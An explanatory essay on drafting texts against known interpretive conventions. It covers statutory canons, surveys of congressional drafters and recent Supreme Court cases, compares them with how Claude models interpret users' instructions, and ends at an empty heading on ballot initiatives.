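# Drafting against known interpretive conventions, and whether ordinary users of AI can do it

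## What does it mean to draft against a known interpretive convention?

Drafting against an interpretive convention means choosing the words of a text knowing how readers will interpret them. An interpretive convention is a settled way of reading a kind of text, regular enough for a writer to learn and plan for. The idea is used mainly in law. American courts read statutes using old presumptions about language, and one defence of holding a legislature to its exact words is that the people who write statutes know those presumptions and can word the text accordingly. AI models that act on written instructions also have regular ways of reading. The people who write those instructions range from engineers who study a model's behaviour to someone typing a first request, and it is an open question whether the legal defence applies to all of them.

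### A ban on dogs, cats and birds

Lawyers call the courts' presumptions canons of construction. The Congressional Research Service, in *Canons of Construction* (2025), describes them as default assumptions about how Congress expresses meaning. Some favour particular outcomes. Under the rule of lenity, for example, a court resolves an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Others concern the ordinary use of language. One of the best known is *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, the principle that mentioning one thing implies leaving out the rest. If Congress has listed specific grounds for liability, a court that applies this canon will not add others.

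Suppose a town council bans "dogs, cats and birds" from its covered market, and a man walks in with a rabbit. Under *expressio unius*, the rabbit may stay, because a court infers from the list of three kinds of animal that the council meant to allow the others. But the council may have wanted no animals near the food and simply written down the three that came to mind. A drafter who knows the canon would write "dogs, cats, birds and other animals", adding the last three words only to displace the default reading. The same inference turns up in ordinary leases. The SPCA, an animal-welfare charity, advises tenants that if a clause prohibits only dogs, they can reasonably assume the landlord has not prohibited cats or rabbits.

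The repair is subject to another canon, though. Under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words at the end of a list cover only things that resemble the listed items. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, finds the idea already in the Digest of Justinian, a compilation of Roman law, where the jurist Labeo decides that a legacy of certain wines "and all sweet things" covers only sweet drinks. In a modern example from Capitol Weekly's *Canons of statutory construction commonly used in California*, a court would probably not apply a licensing law for "cars, motorcycles, scooters, and other motorized vehicles" to boats or planes. So "other animals" very likely covers the rabbit, which is a household pet like the listed animals, but a farmer could argue that it doesn't cover a goat.

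The Pennsylvania Code's *Enumerations* warns drafters about both canons, describing lists as "dangerous" with or without a general term. It advises using the general term alone. A drafter who followed this advice would write "no animals", and would then have to consider whether to exempt guide dogs. Capitol Weekly mentions a milder fix: introducing the list with "including", so that a court is more likely to treat the items as examples.

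A convention is useful to a writer only as far as the writer can predict how it will be applied, and courts don't apply canons mechanically. A court will drop a canon when the context points to a different reading, and judges disagree about which canons are sound. According to the Congressional Research Service, those disagreements can make it hard for Congress to know when a canon might apply or how to write around it.

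Drafters would need no special knowledge of the canons if every English speaker already read that way. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation From The Outside*, tested this on 4,500 Americans. For *expressio unius*, they used a rule very close to the market ban: "No one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats." Jim enters with a pet rabbit. When the sentence was presented as part of a law, 52% of people followed the canon and found no ban on the rabbit. When it was presented as an ordinary rule, only 36% did. The answer that matched the canon was rather sweeping (it ruled out any other prohibition on bringing in "anything"), which may have put some people off. People followed other canons much more often in the same survey. Asked about a law on "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages", 70% took it to mean only alcoholic drinks, in line with *ejusdem generis*.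 Fluent speakers seem to apply some of the canons already, but not reliably *expressio unius*.

It may be teachable, however. In an experiment on about 1,500 American adults, Chen gave some of them a plain explanation of *expressio unius*, using the example of a park sign that allows pets on weekdays and so implies that they are not allowed at weekends. In one scenario, a graphic designer's client wanted an animal-feed label to state "the ingredients from which the feed is made". People who had read the explanation were about 12 percentage points less likely than people who got no guidance to say that the label also had to give the percentage of each ingredient. Chen tested readers, not writers, and does not claim that either answer is correct. Still, the result suggests that the canon is information that a competent speaker of English can lack.

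### Literal readings and intent readings

A literal reading follows only what the words say, while an intent reading follows what the writer probably meant, even where the words don't cover it or say something different. The man with the rabbit relies on a literal reading, and a market inspector who turns him away because the council obviously cared about hygiene relies on an intent reading.

In American law, textualists and purposivists have a similar argument. Textualists think judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words, not the unenacted intentions behind them, while purposivists want judges to carry out what the legislature was trying to achieve. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) illustrates the split with *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*, a 2006 Supreme Court case. Two parents had won a suit against a school district under a federal law on the education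 of children with disabilities. The law allowed courts to award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs", and the parents also wanted to recover what they had paid an expert. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, held that the text covered attorneys' fees and that nothing in it suggested expert fees. Justice Breyer dissented, relying on the law's purpose and the record of Congress's deliberations. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely".

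Textualism differs from literalism. A textualist asks what a reasonable reader would understand the words to mean in context, and the canons are part of the evidence for that. They sometimes lead away from the literal reading. Orange juice is literally a beverage, but *ejusdem generis* still excludes it from the gin-and-bourbon law. In the market example, *expressio unius* and the literal reading agree. Brannon notes that some textualists value the canons because clear rules of interpretation give Congress a background against which to legislate.

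### The same choice in an instruction to a model

An AI model also has to resolve whatever an instruction leaves open. Its interpretive habits are the ways it regularly does this, whether or not anyone has written them down as rules. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing instructions for the company's Claude models, describes one such habit. A programmer who asks Claude "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" (a function is a self-contained piece of code) may get only suggestions, even if they wanted Claude to edit the code. If they write "Change this function to improve its performance" instead, Claude makes the edits.

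A programmer who knows the habit and wants the code changed will pick the blunter sentence. One who does not know it may type the polite version, receive a list of ideas, and wonder why the file hasn't changed. Both sentences are good English, and both programmers may want the same thing. They differ in the same way as the drafter who adds "and other animals" and the drafter who stops at birds.

The comparison with canons is loose in places. Anthropic writes that Claude will "sometimes" only suggest, which describes a tendency rather than a rule, and habits may shift when a new model comes out. The habits also differ from one another, since Claude may stick to the wording of one instruction and follow the purpose of another. Anthropic advises people who want more than the task strictly requires to ask for it. "Create an analytics dashboard" works less well than the same request followed by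 a sentence asking for as many relevant features as possible. This resembles *expressio unius*, since the model may leave out what the writer left out. Yet Anthropic also recommends replacing a bare "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that the answer will be read aloud by a text-to-speech engine that can't pronounce them. Claude can generalise from the explanation and so follow the instruction's purpose beyond its wording. Somebody who expects the model always to read literally, or always to guess intentions reliably, will draft badly for one of these cases.

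### Who writes what

A model usually receives text from more than one writer. The developer is the company that trains the model. An operator is a business or person who builds a product on it, and a user is the person who types requests to that product. Before the user's first message, the developer or operator gives the model standing instructions called the system prompt.

When an airline builds a help assistant on Claude, Anthropic is the developer because it trained the model. The airline is the operator, and its staff write a system prompt about the assistant's role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. A traveller who types "can I change my flight?" is the user. A sample program in Anthropic's guide keeps the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields. The system prompt is a single line, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python," and the user's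 message is a question about sorting a list. When a developer runs a chatbot on its own model, as Anthropic does with its Claude app, the developer is also the operator.

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works on the programmer's own files. According to Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, a chatbot answers questions and waits, whereas Claude Code can read files, run commands and make changes while the programmer watches or steps away. Anthropic is both developer and operator here, and the programmer is the user. But the programmer's message is only a small part of what the model receives, as *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) notes. The same post reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Ordinary users neither wrote that text nor decided to cut it.

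Standing instructions can change how a model interprets a user's request. Anthropic offers two ready-made passages for a system prompt. With one, Claude makes changes by default and, when the user's intent is unclear, infers the most useful action and takes it. With the other, Claude changes files only when the user clearly asks, and answers ambiguous requests with information and recommendations. "Can you suggest some changes" could therefore produce edits in one product and a list of ideas in another, even though both run the same model. A user who learned the convention in the first product would wrongly expect edits from the second.

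### What a writer may be missing

A text may fail to say what its writer meant because the writer is wrong about what a word or phrase means. A council that bans "domestic animals" and means pets has made this mistake, because the phrase also includes cattle. So has a programmer who asks a model to "refactor" code, thinking the word means to make it faster, when it means to reorganise the code without changing what it does. Any competent reader would misunderstand them, and both could correct the mistake with a dictionary.

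A writer can also know the language well without knowing the reader's habits. The drafter who bans "dogs, cats and birds" from the market understands every word of the ban and wants to keep all animals out, but doesn't know that a court will treat the list as complete. The programmer who types "can you suggest some changes" is in the same position. A dictionary wouldn't help either of them, because they understand the words but lack information about the reader.

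Or the writer may not have a settled idea of what they want. Perhaps nobody on the council has a view about rabbits. Brannon observes that a statute may be silent on a case because Congress did not anticipate it, and people who instruct models leave gaps for the same reason. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a post about working with Claude Code, calls such gaps "unknowns" and explains that when Claude meets one, it has to decide based on its best guess of what the writer wants. If the writer has no preference yet, the guess has nothing to match, and knowing every habit of the model would not have helped them write a better instruction.

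A reader can find these cases hard to tell apart, because a list of three animals looks the same whether its author misjudged the court or never thought about rabbits. But the argument that known conventions justify strict reading concerns only whether the writer knows the reader's habits. It assumes that the writer is fluent and had something definite to convey.

The defence is most plausible for a professional drafter, whose job includes writing for a particular interpreter and learning how it reads. If such a person leaves out "and other animals", a court has some reason to treat the omission as a choice. A lay drafter lacks that training, so the same omission may show only that the drafter had never heard of the canon. The defence therefore depends on the writer knowing the convention the reader will apply. It leaves open whether strict reading is fair when the writer did not know the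 convention.

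## Why is a known convention thought to justify reading people by their words?

The best-known wording of this defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Finley v. United States* (1989). Barbara Finley's husband and two of her children died when their plane struck power lines near a San Diego airfield. She could sue the federal government only in a federal court, and she wanted to bring her claims against the city and the power company in the same case. The statute gave federal courts power over claims "against the United States", which the majority took to mean the United States and no one else, so she could not add the others. Justice Antonin Scalia, the Court's leading textualist, wrote the opinion and accepted that Congress could change the outcome. He thought it most important that Congress have "clear interpretive rules" to work with, so that it could tell what effect its words would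 have.

Two years later, in *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), the Court turned this aim into a presumption. An immigration law for farm workers restricted court review of "a determination respecting an application". The government argued that the restriction also blocked a lawsuit over its procedures for all applications. The Court disagreed. It had long presumed that Congress wants people to be able to challenge government agencies in court, and it now presumed "that Congress legislates with knowledge of our basic rules of statutory construction". It reasoned that if Congress knew the rules and wanted to block such lawsuits, it would have used broader words.

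In *Finley* the Court described what Congress should be able to know, and in *McNary* it presumed that Congress does know it. Eidelson and Stephenson (2023), in *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, suspect that judges who recite such presumptions are mostly stating a rule about how courts read, rather than a belief about how legislators work. Taken at face value, though, the two opinions support an argument that runs roughly like this:

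1. Courts read a certain kind of wording in a settled way.
2. The people who write statutes know this.
3. They can therefore predict the effect of a given wording.
4. If they want a different effect, they can choose different words.
5. They chose these words.
6. So a court may give the words their settled effect, even if the writers turn out to have wanted something else.

In the market example, the council knew that a court would treat "dogs, cats and birds" as a complete list. It could have added "and other animals" and didn't, so the rabbit may stay. If the council had never heard of the canon, its choice of words would not have been a choice about whether to allow other animals.

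### Reliance, teaching and coordination

Lawyers use much the same language for three different arguments, and only one of them depends on what the writer of a particular text knew at the time.

The steps above set out the reliance argument. Scalia applied it to old rules such as lenity, which he thought "acquire a sort of prescriptive validity" because the legislature presumably has them in mind when it chooses its words. He imagined the Supreme Court announcing that it would read "is" as "is not", and then doing so consistently. A later Congress that writes "is" probably means "is not", so the Court should read the word that way. This argument requires the knowledge condition to be fully met. If Congress missed the announcement, the Court would read every such statute to mean the opposite of what Congress intended.

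The teaching argument is that strict reading gives writers a reason to draft more carefully, because they can't rely on readers to fix what they wrote. Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, gives an example that supports this in *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010). In 1989 the Court refused to apply a law on federal advisory committees to the American Bar Association because it thought the result would be absurd. Barrett points out that this spared Congress the political consequences of writing an exemption for a powerful group. If the Court had applied the law as written, Congress would have had to add the exemption openly or live without it.

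Holding writers to a convention they didn't know can still teach it to them, but only if they find out afterwards what went wrong and get another chance to write. Congress can learn this way because it legislates every year, unlike a body that writes one set of rules and never returns to them. Even where the teaching works, the person who loses the first case bears the loss, and others benefit from the lesson.

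The coordination argument resembles the case for driving on one side of the road, where the choice of side matters less than everyone keeping to it. If courts follow settled rules, they will tend to reach the same answers, and lawyers can tell clients what a statute requires, regardless of what any legislator had in mind. John Manning, a textualist scholar, describes legislators, judges, officials and the public as sharing "conventions for decoding language in context". A legislature has hundreds of members with different aims, so there may be no single intention behind a statute, but shared conventions still let the legislature communicate.

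This argument doesn't require the writer of the disputed text to have known the rule. But if hardly any writers know it, the rule only helps readers agree with one another. It is still useful for two judges to agree about the rabbit, but the rule gives them no reason to say that the council chose the result.

### Barrett's ordinary reader

Barrett later defended textualism without relying on well-informed drafters. In *Congressional Insiders and Outsiders* (2017), she says that some theories of interpretation take the view of a congressional insider, who understands the legislature's procedures and practices. She says textualism takes the view of an outsider, who has the words of the statute and an ordinary command of English. She prefers the outsider's view because she thinks judges should be faithful to the people the law governs, most of whom know little about how Congress works. In *Progressive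 Textualism*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse quote her description of textualists as "agents of the people". If Congress directs a command to citizens, Barrett argues, it is "both sensible and fair" for courts to interpret it "as its recipients would".

On this view, the market sign means what a shopper would take it to mean, whether or not the council had heard of *expressio unius*. Barrett accepts that a canon is then only as good as its match with ordinary usage, which she calls an empirical question. The survey evidence given earlier suggests that *ejusdem generis* matches ordinary usage fairly well and *expressio unius* does not.

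Barrett's defence rests on fair notice to the reader rather than on the writer's knowledge. Scalia made a related point against judges who enforce a lawmaker's unexpressed intentions, using a story about the emperor Nero, who supposedly posted his edicts so high on the pillars that people could not easily read them. Eidelson and Stephenson use the same story to criticise conventions that only Congress and the courts know, because citizens can't read those either. Doerfler (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of language, arguing that context consists of information salient to both author and audience. For statutes, the audience includes the people who have to obey them as well as the officials who administer them.

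People who put the ordinary reader first can still disagree about what evidence a court should use. Eskridge and Nourse (2021) want textualists to consider legislators' explanations of a statute to ordinary readers, which they call "republican evidence". If the council had handed out leaflets saying "please leave all pets at home", their approach would let a court consider the leaflets, whereas a strict textualist would look only at the sign.

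Tsoi, writing in the *University of Richmond Law Review* in 2025, argues that Barrett's defence makes two unjustified assumptions. The first is that serving the people means always reading as an outsider. People may reasonably expect an agency to carry out a command that outsiders can't understand, as long as the agency can. The second is that reading as an outsider means reading as a textualist. Even in criminal law, where fair warning matters most, it doesn't follow that a defendant could fairly be expected to arrive at the textualist's reading. Tsoi thinks the defence is appealing because it relies on rules about fair notice, but that it extends them too far in using them to justify textualism in general.

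Barrett could answer the point about agencies by limiting her argument to laws that address the general public. The objection about defendants is harder to answer. Textualist judges use dictionaries, canons and the structure of whole statutes, and a shopper at the market gate has none of these. If the shopper would reach a different answer from the judge, fair notice counts against the judge's reading.

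Fair notice also matters much less for most instructions to AI models. A statute binds people who did not write it and who need to rely on its words. When a programmer asks Claude to suggest changes to a function, usually nobody else is relying on the wording, and the programmer is the one harmed if Claude reads it too strictly. An operator's system prompt affects other people, but they may never see it. Barrett's argument therefore does little to justify strict reading here, and the case for it has to rest mainly on what the writer knows.

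### Can an old rule become part of what a statute says?

The reliance argument is hardest to defend for substantive canons, which favour particular results. Examples are lenity and the rule that a federal law doesn't expose the states to lawsuits unless Congress clearly says so. These canons trouble textualists because a court that applies one may have to reject the most natural reading of the words. Textualists often answer that the established canons are now background rules, which Congress has known about for so long that they have become part of what its words convey.

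Barrett rejected this defence in 2010. She argued that if courts once had the power to create such canons, nothing explains why they would have lost it, and if they never had it, a canon's age doesn't excuse judges who keep using it.

Eidelson and Stephenson call the defence "bootstrapping" and begin with its limits. It can't support a canon that is newer than the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the recently developed major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to give an agency extraordinary power, to a provision that Congress had last amended in 1990. The defence also fails if legislators never paid attention to the canon. If you sent a friend a code book for writing to you and then learned that they had never opened it, it would make no sense to keep decoding their letters with it. Even where Congress has relied on a canon, courts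 could announce that they will stop using it for future statutes.

Their deeper objection is that a writer can predict how readers will interpret words without intending that meaning. They discuss *Commonwealth v. Davis*, a Kentucky case from 1876. Two teenagers pooled their money to buy whiskey, and prosecutors charged one of them under a law against selling, lending or giving alcohol to a minor. "Give" can mean to make a gift or simply to supply, and the defendant had done only the second. Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner thought lenity favoured the narrower meaning. But legislators who wanted to ban only gifts, and who noticed the ambiguity, would surely have written something clearer rather than trust a court to find the ambiguity and resolve it by lenity.

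The same article gives a family example. One parent wants dinner at 6:30 and the other at 6:15, and their child is usually fifteen minutes late. They agree to tell him "dinner at 6:15". The parent who prefers 6:30 expects dinner to start then, but the words still mean 6:15, and if the child obeys for once, he should arrive at 6:15. Similarly, Congress might expect courts to exempt states from a law about "any recipient of Federal assistance" without using the phrase to mean "any recipient except a state".

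MacPhee (2025), in *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons*, answers that this criticism treats Congress as one person. For a textualist, the law is what the text means to a reasonable reader in context, and what legislators knew or expected is irrelevant. Reasonable readers rely on more than grammar. MacPhee uses an old example from the jurist Pufendorf, a law that punishes anyone who "drew blood in the streets". No sensible reader would apply it to a surgeon who opens the vein of someone who has collapsed there. MacPhee argues that lenity works similarly, because people read criminal laws with fair warning in mind. This defence doesn't rely on a canon's age, and MacPhee concedes that most substantive canons probably fail the reasonable-reader test.

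The surgeon example gives lenity little support. In a criminal law, "drew blood" suggests violence, and a reader can see that without any rule in favour of defendants. Eidelson and Stephenson already accept common-sense inferences like this, noting that a shop sign saying "Everything Is On Sale" doesn't cover the cash register. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary readers also have lenity's values in mind, and MacPhee's evidence for that comes largely from judges and legal writers such as Blackstone and Chief Justice Marshall. MacPhee's reasonable reader may also know legal history that an average person might not, which makes this reader seem rather like a lawyer.

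The two sides are closer than they seem on whether the writer's knowledge matters. Eidelson and Stephenson deny that knowing about a substantive canon makes it part of what the writer said, and MacPhee doesn't think the writer's knowledge matters. Neither view gives much support to the reliance argument as Scalia applied it to lenity.

The argument is stronger for conventions about language. A drafter who knows that courts treat lists as complete can use a bare list to mean "these and no others", and a court that knows the drafter knows this can read the list that way. Part of the argument is also about fairness, which doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. A writer who foresaw how a court would read a text, and could easily have changed the wording, has little ground to complain about the result.

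### Five conditions

Neither the Court nor these scholars say when a writer's knowledge is enough to justify a strict reading. Though none of them has proposed such a list, their disagreements suggest five conditions: the writer knows the convention, the convention is stable, it is easy to displace, misreadings are discovered, and the writer is better placed than the reader to prevent them.

The justification requires that the writer actually know the convention when writing. The friend who hasn't opened the code book doesn't know the code, even if the reader presumes otherwise. But the writer needn't know the convention's name or be able to state it as a rule. A programmer who has noticed that "can you suggest" tends to produce suggestions knows enough. Researchers have asked congressional drafters directly whether they know the canons.

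A writer who knows the convention can still be misread if it changes before anyone reads the text. In *Overlooked Temporal Issues in Statutory Interpretation* (2008), Slocum finds that courts frequently create and modify interpretive rules but seldom ask whether a new rule should apply only to later statutes. A rule can also be too unsettled to learn. In *Textualism's Defining Moment* (2023), Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia identify at least twelve categories of choices that textualists face in hard cases, and they think the Supreme Court sends lower courts less than clear messages about them. Change is especially a problem for writers who have adapted to a reader's faults. If parents say "6:15" because their child always comes fifteen minutes late to a 6:30 dinner, the food won't be ready on the day he comes on time.

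Displacing the convention has to be easy, or the writer's silence may only reflect the difficulty of doing so. The market council needs three more words. Congress may need votes it doesn't have, because a clause that openly exposes states to lawsuits can lose a bill some of its supporters. Eidelson and Stephenson point out that making some laws harder to pass is part of the non-textualist case for substantive canons. The writer also has to know which words will work. Blackstone wrote that even the most general words a drafter could devise would not bind the king unless the statute named him, and under a rule like that, adding "and other persons" would have no effect.

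Writers can correct only the misreadings they hear about. Congress heard about *Finley* and in 1990 passed a law that let federal courts take related claims against additional defendants, though too late for Finley's own case. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 predecessor to Brannon's report notes that Congress overrides the Court's interpretations fairly often, but the process can be long and uncertain. Other misreadings never reach a court. If a shopper wrongly thinks the market ban covers guide dogs and stays away, the council may never find out.

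Finally, strict reading makes most sense when the writer can prevent a mistake more easily than the reader can. A judge who applies a statute from 1946 can't ask its drafters what they meant, but they could have added a sentence when they wrote it. With everyday instructions, the reader can often prevent the mistake more easily. In a 2023 opinion, Barrett imagined a grocer who tells a clerk to "buy apples". The clerk knows that this doesn't authorise an unlimited number. The grocer could have specified a maximum, but it is easier for the clerk to use common sense or ask. An AI model that can ask the user a question before acting is closer to the clerk's position than to the judge's.

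Meeting one of these conditions can partly make up for not meeting another. A programmer who doesn't know Claude's habits and gets a list of ideas instead of an edited file can see the problem immediately and fix it with one more sentence, so not knowing the convention does very little harm. It would do more harm if Claude had worked unattended for an hour on the wrong reading, and more still if Claude had left out something the programmer never thought to check.

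## Do professional drafters know the conventions themselves?

The people who draft federal statutes should be the writers most likely to know how courts will read their work, because most are lawyers and courts publish their reasons. Yet until 2013, the only researchers to have asked them about it were Nourse and Schacter, who interviewed eighteen Senate staffers, nearly all from one committee. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional counsels, the staff responsible for drafting, over five months in 2011 and 2012, asking each the same 171 questions. They chose staff because elected members don't write the text themselves.

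The counsels volunteered from a population of about 650, and those interested in interpretation may have been more likely to take part. As far as the records show, they were also older than a comparison group and had attended higher-ranked law schools. Both probably make Congress look better informed than it is. Because a drafter can follow a canon without knowing its name, Gluck and Bressman asked about most canons twice, once by describing the idea in plain language and once by name.

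### What the drafters knew

Gluck and Bressman sort the canons into four groups, according to whether drafters knew that courts used them and whether they wrote accordingly.

Canons that drafters both know and use are "feedback canons". One is the presumption against preemption, under which courts read an ambiguous federal statute as leaving state law in force. About 80% of the counsels knew either this canon or a related one protecting the states' traditional functions. Of those, 65% said at least one of the two played a role in their drafting. But many did not know what the canon does. Asked how courts would resolve an ambiguity about preemption, only 6% said in favour of state law, which is the usual answer. Twice as many said the opposite, and 60% thought it would depend on things like the court and the area of law. Knowing the canon reminded them to settle the question in the text, but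 it didn't help them predict what a court would do if they failed to, and the reliance argument depends on that ability.

The drafters knew more about how lists are interpreted than their recognition of the canons' names would suggest. Some 65% did not recognise *ejusdem generis*, and 85% did not recognise the related *noscitur a sociis*, under which courts interpret an unclear word in a list by looking at its neighbours. Yet 71% said that the items in a statutory list always or often relate to one another, though Gluck and Bressman admit that this is a looser idea than either canon. On *expressio unius*, a third said that naming some items always or often excludes the rest, and another 5% said a list is closed unless the text indicates otherwise. Most of the others said they add "including" or a catch-all phrase when they want a list to stay open. Only 10% thought that lists usually include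 more than they name.

Several of these counsels said they don't know any Latin, but a drafter who adds "including" to keep a list open is still drafting against *expressio unius*, the convention that listing some things excludes others. Gluck and Bressman call such rules "approximation canons" because they rest on courts' rough guesses about how drafters write, which are sometimes wrong. About 13% of the counsels chose none of the answers on *expressio unius*, and nearly all of that group commented that drafters are often sloppy, that lists are dangerous, or that people forget to think about what an exception implies.

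"Rejected canons" are ones that drafters know but don't follow. One is the rule against superfluities, under which courts assume that no word in a statute merely repeats another. It was one of the best-known canons, recognised by 62%, but 18% said it rarely applies to what they write and another 45% said it only sometimes does. Drafters repeat themselves to be sure of covering everything, and because a senator or lobbyist wants to see a particular word. In one bill that covered "medical service providers", drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups, although the phrase already covered them. A court applying the canon might infer that "medical service providers" does not include hospitals, since otherwise the extra word would be redundant. Hospitals would then fall outside any other section that mentioned only "medical service providers".

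Drafters also knew that judges use dictionaries. The Supreme Court used them in 225 opinions from 2000 to 2010, compared with 16 in the 1960s. More than half of the counsels said that drafters rarely or never consult one, and one remarked, "Scalia is a bright guy, but no one uses a freaking dictionary." The counsels were more sympathetic to the presumption that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, and 93% said this was the goal. But different committees write different parts of large bills without talking to each other much. Only 9% said that drafters often or always intend a word to keep its meaning across statutes on unrelated subjects.

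These rejected canons are a problem for the reliance argument even though the drafters meet the knowledge condition. The drafter who added "hospitals" knew the canon but didn't choose the result, because the word was meant for someone other than a judge. A careless drafter who ignores a known rule can fairly be said to accept the risk, but this is less fair to one who could not have passed the bill without the extra word.

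Finally, there are "disconnected canons", which drafters neither know nor follow. The best examples are clear statement rules, such as the rule on lawsuits against states, which require unmistakable language. Two-thirds of the counsels said they had heard of such rules, and about 30% thought they could name one, but only six (4%) named a real one. This is a problem because a clear statement rule can work as intended only if drafters know when they need the special wording.

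Lenity, which Scalia presumed legislatures have in mind, may belong here too. Of the 65 counsels who had worked on criminal legislation, 35% recognised the name. More may have known the idea, but Gluck and Bressman didn't ask about it in plain language. They had cut that question to keep the interview under an hour, since they hadn't expected so many people to be unfamiliar with the term.

### A code the courts haven't learned

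Drafters also have conventions of their own. When a statute involves several agencies, they use "in consultation with" to mean that one agency takes the lead and "jointly" to mean that the agencies share authority. Without being asked about any particular phrase, 46 of the 137 counsels said that Congress uses special wording for this purpose. Gluck and Bressman found at least 125 statutes that use such wording for agencies issuing rules together, but no federal decision that expressly relied on it to settle which agency's interpretation should prevail. Perhaps "in consultation with" is clear enough that people seldom litigate it. But if courts are missing these signals, the judges are the ones who don't know the convention.

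### Learning rules that change

Courts contribute to the difficulty. In the same survey, 81% of the counsels said that more consistent use of the canons by courts would affect how they draft.

Mendelson (2018), in *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation*, tracked more than thirty canons through the Supreme Court's first ten years under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. Some canons with a long history almost disappeared, and the justices created others. They declined to apply even the most frequently discussed canons 20 to 30% of the time, often for reasons that would have been hard to foresee. The Supreme Court mostly takes difficult cases, so drafters should be able to predict ordinary ones more accurately, though difficult cases are where they most need to know which reading the court will adopt.

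In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled the canon that congressional drafters knew best, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that canon, which came from the 1984 decision *Chevron*, courts accepted a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 82% of the counsels knew *Chevron* by name, and 58% said it played a role in their drafting. Many used it as a warning to be precise if they wanted to control an agency. A few took comfort from it when they couldn't agree on anything clearer. A drafter who had left a term vague in 2011, correctly expecting courts to defer to the agency, could now find a court interpreting the term for itself.

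### Must a canon describe how Congress writes?

Textualists answer that a canon can be justified even if it doesn't describe Congress. Scalia and Garner didn't think it mattered whether the rule against superfluities matched political reality, because courts that overlook sloppy drafting encourage more of it. If legislators can't spot useless words themselves, they "ought to hire eagle-eyed editors". Scalia also believed that courts have a duty to make the body of law coherent, and Manning argues that the conventions textualists apply are those of lawyers as a community.

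These replies replace the reliance argument with arguments about teaching and coordination. The teaching argument is weak for the rejected canons, since drafters have already learned the rule against superfluities and still write "hospitals". An editor could spot the redundant word but couldn't tell the senator to do without it. Gluck and Bressman allow that more consistent courts might change this. A committee counsel could then explain to a lobbyist that the extra word would do more harm than good in court.

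The coordination defence of the canons doesn't require Congress to know them, so the survey can't refute it. But it does require judges to apply the canons consistently, and Gluck and Bressman argue that federal courts never have. Mendelson's figures support their point about consistency. Gluck and Bressman add that a system designed for coordination would be much simpler, perhaps with a short list of rules in a fixed order. Fair warning is a better defence of lenity, and it holds even if no drafter has heard of the rule.

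### The tariff case

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court justices argued about what Congress knows and what readers can expect of it. A 1977 law allows the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. President Trump had relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The Court held, six to three, that the law doesn't authorise tariffs.

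In 1975 a specialised appeals court interpreted the same words in an older law to allow limited tariffs under President Nixon, and Congress reused the words two years later. The government cited a House committee report to argue that Congress "indisputably knew of" the decision. The majority replied that even if Congress knew, this was not enough. The Court assumes that Congress has adopted a judicial reading only when that reading is well settled, and one narrow decision by a lower court did not settle it. The Court had merely presumed knowledge in *McNary*, but here it had some evidence of knowledge and also required the reading to be well settled.

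Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, who both joined the majority, disagreed about what justifies the major questions doctrine and its demand for clear words. Barrett considers it common sense about communication. In an earlier case, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says "make sure the kids have fun". She argued that most people would think the babysitter went too far by taking the children on a two-day trip to an amusement park. Gorsuch answered that the trip plainly is fun. He thinks people object because they hold a background norm about delegated authority, and that they might not object in a community that raises children collectively. He considers the doctrine a clear statement rule that protects Congress's constitutional powers. He also complained that Barrett "has offered no evidence" about what people expect when Congress delegates power.

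In Gluck and Bressman's earlier survey, 99% of counsels said that drafters intend agencies to fill in details of implementation. Only 28% said the same of major policy questions, 33% of major political questions and 38% of major economic ones. This fits Barrett's account fairly well, although her reasonable reader is supposed to be an outsider and these counsels are insiders.

The survey gives less support to the idea that drafters write with a clear statement rule in mind, since few could name one. Gorsuch's argument doesn't depend on their doing so, because he derives the rule from the Constitution. He also argues that the rule is old, citing a 1786 English case in which judges held that the Company of Cutlers could not seize a member's badly made forks without express power from Parliament. But he accepts that the principle may have "receded from view" in the later twentieth century, when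 the Court was encouraging broad delegations. Congress passed the tariff law's key words in that period. As Gorsuch points out, the law's drafters could easily have written "duties", but to see the need for it they would have had to anticipate a rule that the Court was neglecting.

### Who in Congress knows what

Even when some congressional staff know a canon, they may be concentrated in a few committees. Of the 23 counsels who recognised lenity, 15 worked for the House or Senate Judiciary Committees, which handle most criminal law. Another committee that adds a criminal penalty to a farm bill may have nobody who has heard of lenity.

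The work of drafting is also divided. According to Gluck and Bressman, committee staff, who are the subject experts, often supply the policy as an outline or bullet points, and professional drafters in the nonpartisan Offices of Legislative Counsel turn it into statutory text. On some committees, including Senate Finance, members vote on a plain-language description, not the statutory wording. So the person who knows how a court will treat a list may not know whether anyone wanted to keep rabbits out, and the members who do know may never have read the list. When a court presumes that "Congress" knew its rules and chose its words accordingly, it treats Congress as a single writer with knowledge that even full-time drafters have only in part and to different degrees.

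## How does law treat people who draft without knowing the conventions?

Unlike members of Congress who vote on a summary, voters who decide a ballot initiative usually have no staff who know the full text. In about half of American states, a private group can write a law and collect signatures to put it to a public vote. Courts make allowances for people who write their own wills, sue without a lawyer or sign a company's standard form. They could also read initiatives more leniently than statutes from a legislature, but they often presume that the voters knew the law.

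### Ballot initiatives

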